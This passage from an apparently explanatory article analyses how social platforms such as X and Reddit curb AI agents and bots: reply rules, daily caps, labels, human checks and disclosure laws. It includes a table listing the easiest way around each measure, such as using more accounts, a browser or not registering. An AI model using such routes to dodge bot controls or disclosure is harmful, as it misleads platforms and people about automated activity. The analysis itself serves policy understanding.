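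It is hard to tell whether bots caused Digg to close. Its operators gave no figures that would separate the bots' share of votes from other problems, and bots are a more comfortable explanation than a lack of interest, though the operators mentioned that too. Digg's official account on X, quoted by the Daily Dot, attributed the layoffs to not having found "the right product-market fit", and Mezzell's statement described the difficulty of competing with established platforms. Mezzell called the closure a "Hard Reset" and kept a small core team.

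### Comparing the tools

The table compares the measures by the feedback route they affect and the easiest way around them.

| Measure | Platform | Route affected | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on apps that pay for posts | X | All, through owners' motives | Direct payment from sponsors |
| Automated replies only when summoned | X | Reply loop | Original posts, or a browser |
| Daily caps | X | All, for the busiest accounts | More accounts, or $3 a month |
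| Ban on automated likes | X | Ranking loop | Likes through a browser |
| Labels | Reddit, X | None directly | Not registering |
| Check for a person | Reddit | All, if it stops the account | A person unlocks the device |
| Account removal | X, Reddit | All | New accounts |
| Lower ranking for short posts | X, briefly | Ranking loop | Longer posts |

The reply rule has an advantage over most of the other measures because X doesn't have to decide whether an account is a bot. Every reply through the self-serve API is automated by definition, so the block applies to harmful and harmless programs alike, including useful bots that used to answer without an invitation. Checks and removals allow useful bots but depend on detection, which wrongly flags some accounts, misses others, and gives spammers a reason to adapt.

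Unlike measures that lower the gain, a daily cap on replies has no effect until an account reaches it. Most agents would write fewer than two hundred replies a day, so a thread with a gain of 1.2 would grow just as fast under a cap of that size until its busiest participants reached the limit. The cap limits the damage a single account can do in a day, which helps against a runaway script but not against thousands of moderately active accounts.

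Labels help readers judge what they are reading. X requires them too, along with a statement in the bot's profile of who operates it. Some laws also require disclosure. Since 2019, California has banned undisclosed bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. But labels don't affect how many agents see a post or how likely they are to answer it, so labels alone don't change the loop gain.

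A label could lower the gain if software acted on it. An agent's owner could tell it not to answer labelled accounts, or a platform could leave their votes and replies out of its ranking. If half the agents in a thread with a gain of 1.2 were labelled, and every agent ignored labelled accounts, only posts by unlabelled agents would draw replies from agents, and the gain would fall to about 0.6. Owners would then have a reason not to register their agents, since labelled agents would lose an audience.
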